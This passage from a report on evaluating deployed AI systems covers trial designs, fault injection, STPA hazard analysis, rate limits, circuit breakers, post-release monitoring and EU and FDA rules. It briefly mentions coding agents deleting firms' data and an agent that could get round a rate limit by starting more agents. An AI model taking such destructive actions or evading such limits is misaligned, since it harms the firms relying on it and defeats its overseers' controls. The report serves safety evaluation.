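$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as many people for the same precision. For 20 clinics with 500 patients each and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is about 11, so 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 900 would if randomised one by one. The Veterans Health Administration could run its colonoscopy trial this way because it has so many facilities. Even a large cluster trial misses effects that cross between clusters. Spammers who learn to beat a filter in one city can use the same trick everywhere.

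If a company has only one city or market to test in, it can turn the system on and off for randomly chosen periods. This works when the effects end soon after the system is turned off. A traffic jam clears overnight, but a habit of relying on software, as suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study, can carry over into the periods without it. Experimenters can use longer periods and discard the first days of each, but that leaves them with fewer periods to compare.

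To detect slow effects, evaluators need a *held-out group* that does not receive the system for years, if ever. Such a group can reveal a gradual loss of skill, or patients doing worse while a model's AUC rises. SPARRA's developers did not have one, so they could not measure the score's effects. If the system changes a market, the group has to be outside that market. Otherwise, in the earlier example of the buying agent, the group would also pay the higher prices the agent caused, and a useless agent would seem to save its users money.

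Exempting a few random cases from a system's decisions also helps with selective recording. A bank that rejects 10,000 applicants could still lend 5,000 dollars each to 100 of them, chosen at random. If 30 repay nothing, the bank loses 150,000 dollars and learns, to within about 9 percentage points, the default rate among people it normally rejects. In medicine, such an experiment may harm someone's health. Corbin and colleagues consider randomisation appropriate when experts are unsure which option is better, a state called equipoise.

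### Fault injection

In *fault injection*, engineers cause a fault on purpose, such as a cut network connection or wrong sensor values, and see what else fails. Feeding an oversized feature file to a single test machine could have exposed the crash that later disrupted Cloudflare's network.

The same method can test people. The factory from the previous section could slip 50 parts with known faults past its inspection program each month and count how many the human inspector catches. If the count falls from 40 to 20 over a year, the inspector has become a less reliable backup, even if the program's score is unchanged. Turning the program off for a shift would then help managers tell whether the inspector trusts it too much or has lost skill.

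Fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think of, at the scale they try. Cutting one robotaxi's link to its remote operators would not have revealed what happened in the San Francisco blackout, when too many cars sent help requests at once. A better test would have a large part of the fleet send requests within a few minutes. Injecting faults into a live system can also cause the accident that engineers hope to prevent, so it makes sense to start with a copy.

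### Hazard analysis of the whole control structure

One common method for choosing which faults to test is failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this suits hardware, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software failures have systematic causes, which remain until someone changes the design. Focusing on individual components also misses failures caused by interactions between working parts.

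System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues, starts from the whole system. For a robotaxi fleet, the steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a stopped car in front of an ambulance.
2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. It would include the cars, the remote operators, the company's managers and the city's emergency dispatchers.
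3. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time.
4. They look for reasons why each dangerous case might occur.

One command in this diagram is the operator's confirmation that a car may cross a dark junction. In step 3 the analysts would consider a confirmation that comes too late, and in step 4 they might realise that many cars could request confirmation at once. No component fails in this scenario, so a component-by-component search could easily miss it.

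This scenario is easy to find after the blackout, but analysts might not have found it beforehand or given it priority over dozens of others. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a team still needs simulation, drills or real data to judge how much each scenario matters.

### Which method suits which mechanism

In the table, "yes" means a well-run version of the method can measure the effect. "Partly" means it can do so only in some cases, such as when simulated people react realistically or a trial lasts long enough. The entries are judgments based on how each method works. STPA isn't included because it can identify any of these mechanisms as a possibility but doesn't measure them.

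| Mechanism | Simulation | Silent deployment | Staged release | Cluster or period trial | Held-out group | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's actions change its next input | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Predictions change outcomes | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | no |
| The system learns from data it shaped | partly | no | no | partly | yes | no |
| A fault spreads through dependencies | partly | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
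| Many copies fail together | yes | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| Other people or programs adapt | partly | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| People lose skill or stop checking | no | no | no | partly | yes | yes |

### Limiting the harm when a test misses something

If a faulty system takes $r$ harmful actions an hour, each action costs $c$, and people need $t$ hours to stop it, then

$$\text{harm}=r\times t\times c.$$

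A rate limit reduces $r$. If an agent wrongly refunds 600 customers an hour, at 50 dollars each, for two hours before anyone notices, the mistake costs 60,000 dollars. With a limit of 20 refunds an hour, it costs 2,000 dollars. But on a busy day when 100 customers an hour deserve a refund, 80 of them have to wait. The benefit follows from arithmetic as long as nobody can get round the limit, for example by starting more agents.

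A *circuit breaker* reduces $t$ by stopping activity automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold. The best evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash, after which the price of E-mini futures steadied. This is a single event, the price might have recovered without the pause, and the pause did not protect individual shares. A sensitive breaker can also trip by mistake. If this happens in one hour out of 1,000, a service that runs all year will stop unnecessarily about nine times.

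Making actions reversible reduces $c$. For example, Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, delays deletions by 48 hours. Railway has to pay for storage it would otherwise free, and customers who want sensitive data deleted immediately may object. The coding-agent cases are fairly good evidence for this safeguard, because the firms that recovered all their data did so from copies the agent could not reach. But a payment to a stranger or a message to a customer may be impossible to reverse.

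Spare fallback capacity is expensive because it is idle most of the time. In the robotaxi example, each operator clears two requests a minute, so a surge of 270 a minute needs 135 operators instead of 70. It is hard to justify paying 65 more people who are needed only in a rare blackout. Companies rarely publish what happens to their queues in an emergency, so there is little direct evidence about how much spare capacity is enough.

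Using different models protects against shared faults only as far as their errors are independent. If two models each fail on a share $p$ of cases and their failures have a correlation of $\rho$, both fail on a share

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=5\%$, this is 0.25% when the failures are independent and about 2.6% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, most of the benefit is lost, but the company still has to test, secure and update two models. Language models in the earlier tests often shared errors, so the benefit in practice may be small.

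Safeguards also add new interactions. Waymo's precautionary confirmation requests created the queue during the blackout. Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt the market may rush to sell first. Engineers therefore need to include safeguards in the simulation, the drill and the hazard analysis, rather than add them after testing.

### Monitoring after release

Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, argue that medical models need continuous validation. For example, EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, soon went out of date as patients' results improved, but its successor didn't appear until about 13 years after the original. Retraining on recent data doesn't fully solve the problem. If the rate of some outcome rises steadily from 10% to 20% over five years, a model trained on all five years will predict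 a rate of about 15%, which was right in the middle of the period but is too low by the end.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest scoring each prediction when its outcome arrives and letting the model update itself from the results. They acknowledge that methods for validating such models are still lacking. The idea is sensible when the change comes from outside the model, such as better surgery. But Corbin and colleagues caution that careless updating can do more harm than good when a model's own warnings have prevented the outcomes it predicted.

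Monitoring can show that results have changed, but attributing the change to the system takes a comparison. In the Veterans Health Administration's colonoscopy trial, the detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at the facilities that received the software and fell by 0.7 at those without it. The difference between the two changes is

$$4.2-(-0.7)=4.9\text{ points}.$$

This is a fair estimate of the software's effect if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. If every facility had received the software at once, nobody could have told how much of the change it caused.

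*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing deployed systems as a statistical problem. The auditor sets a measurable limit, such as a maximum error rate for any group of patients, and keeps estimating the risk that the system has crossed it, even though some outcomes arrive late or never. The statistics matter because frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs an ordinary test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weekly results are independent.

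The auditor also has to decide what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. More data could not have settled which of these standards of fairness should apply.

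Records that companies keep for regulators can mislead in a similar way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes an "evaluation contract" that states in advance what a comparison measures, over how much use, in what conditions and against what alternative. Without one, a company whose cars had 20 crashes in 4 million miles may look worse than one whose cars had 10 in 1 million, although the first company's crash rate is half as high. For a claim about how a robotaxi fleet copes with blackouts, the right measure of use would be the number of large blackouts the fleet has been through, not the miles it has driven.

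Mukundan and colleagues add that showing predictions are accurate and showing decisions are useful require separate evidence, because the value of a decision also depends on how people respond to it. They want institutions to write down the claim behind each use of a system, the evidence for it, and what they will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use or reconsidering past decisions.

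### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops covers only high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The Act's high-risk category includes many uses in hiring and credit, as well as AI in some regulated products.

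This rule doesn't cover a fixed model that changes outcomes through its predictions, such as the radiotherapy model that leads doctors to withhold treatment. But the same article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. That wider requirement may cover such a model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, counts feedback loops among the causes of the data shifts that robustness is concerned with.

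Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies to monitor their high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. Companies must collect and analyse performance data and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, according to the version in *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article doesn't require a comparison group, so a company could track accuracy carefully and still miss harm from a self-fulfilling prediction.

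The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, delayed much of this. Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Monitoring under Article 72 checks compliance with the same requirements, so there will be little to check before those dates. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, but it no longer has to issue a binding template. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

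In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the device and how the manufacturer will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. The plans cover changes to the device, but many coupling effects begin with changes in the people around it.

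All device makers must report adverse events, but a report requires someone to connect the harm with the device. A doctor who misses an adenoma after months of relying on software has nothing obvious to report. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after deployment, though some people in the industry think its present powers are enough. The agency's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release.

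The FDA has begun to pay for outside monitoring. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it develop an evaluation method. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The project is too new to have produced results.

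### How much can developers learn before release?

Khlaaf believes that better analysis before release can achieve a lot if developers first define the conditions in which a system should work. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving. A car that operates only in dry weather on mapped streets has a manageable list of hazards. A general-purpose model without such limits has so many possible uses that, in Khlaaf's view, nobody can properly assess its risks.

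Several cases support this position. Engineers could have found Cloudflare's memory limit and Boeing's dependence on a single sensor without releasing anything. The driving benchmarks also suggest that a well-designed test can predict much more than a poor one, since NAVSIM's open-loop score ranked systems in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving in Bench2Drive. There is also an ethical argument, because the people on whom a company tries out a released system have often not agreed to take part, and some, like the patient in the delayed ambulance, are not even its customers.

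Vadlamani and colleagues put more weight on learning after release. They accept that tests before release catch some kinds of failure, but argue that none can fully anticipate how a system will behave among people who change in response to it. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar argument about markets. The freelance cover letters illustrate this, because before AI writing tools spread, there was no record of how employers would treat letters that anyone could produce in seconds.

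The disagreement is partly about different mechanisms. Developers can do much more before release about compounding errors, technical dependencies and overloaded fallbacks, because the reactions involved are mostly physical or mechanical. They are less able to predict how rivals, spammers or employers will adapt, or what doctors will be able to do after five years with a tool. Developers have to do some of their learning about those effects during deployment, but a company can still choose whether to learn from ten cities or from the whole country. It has to choose before release, because it can no longer limit the deployment to ten cities once everyone has the system.
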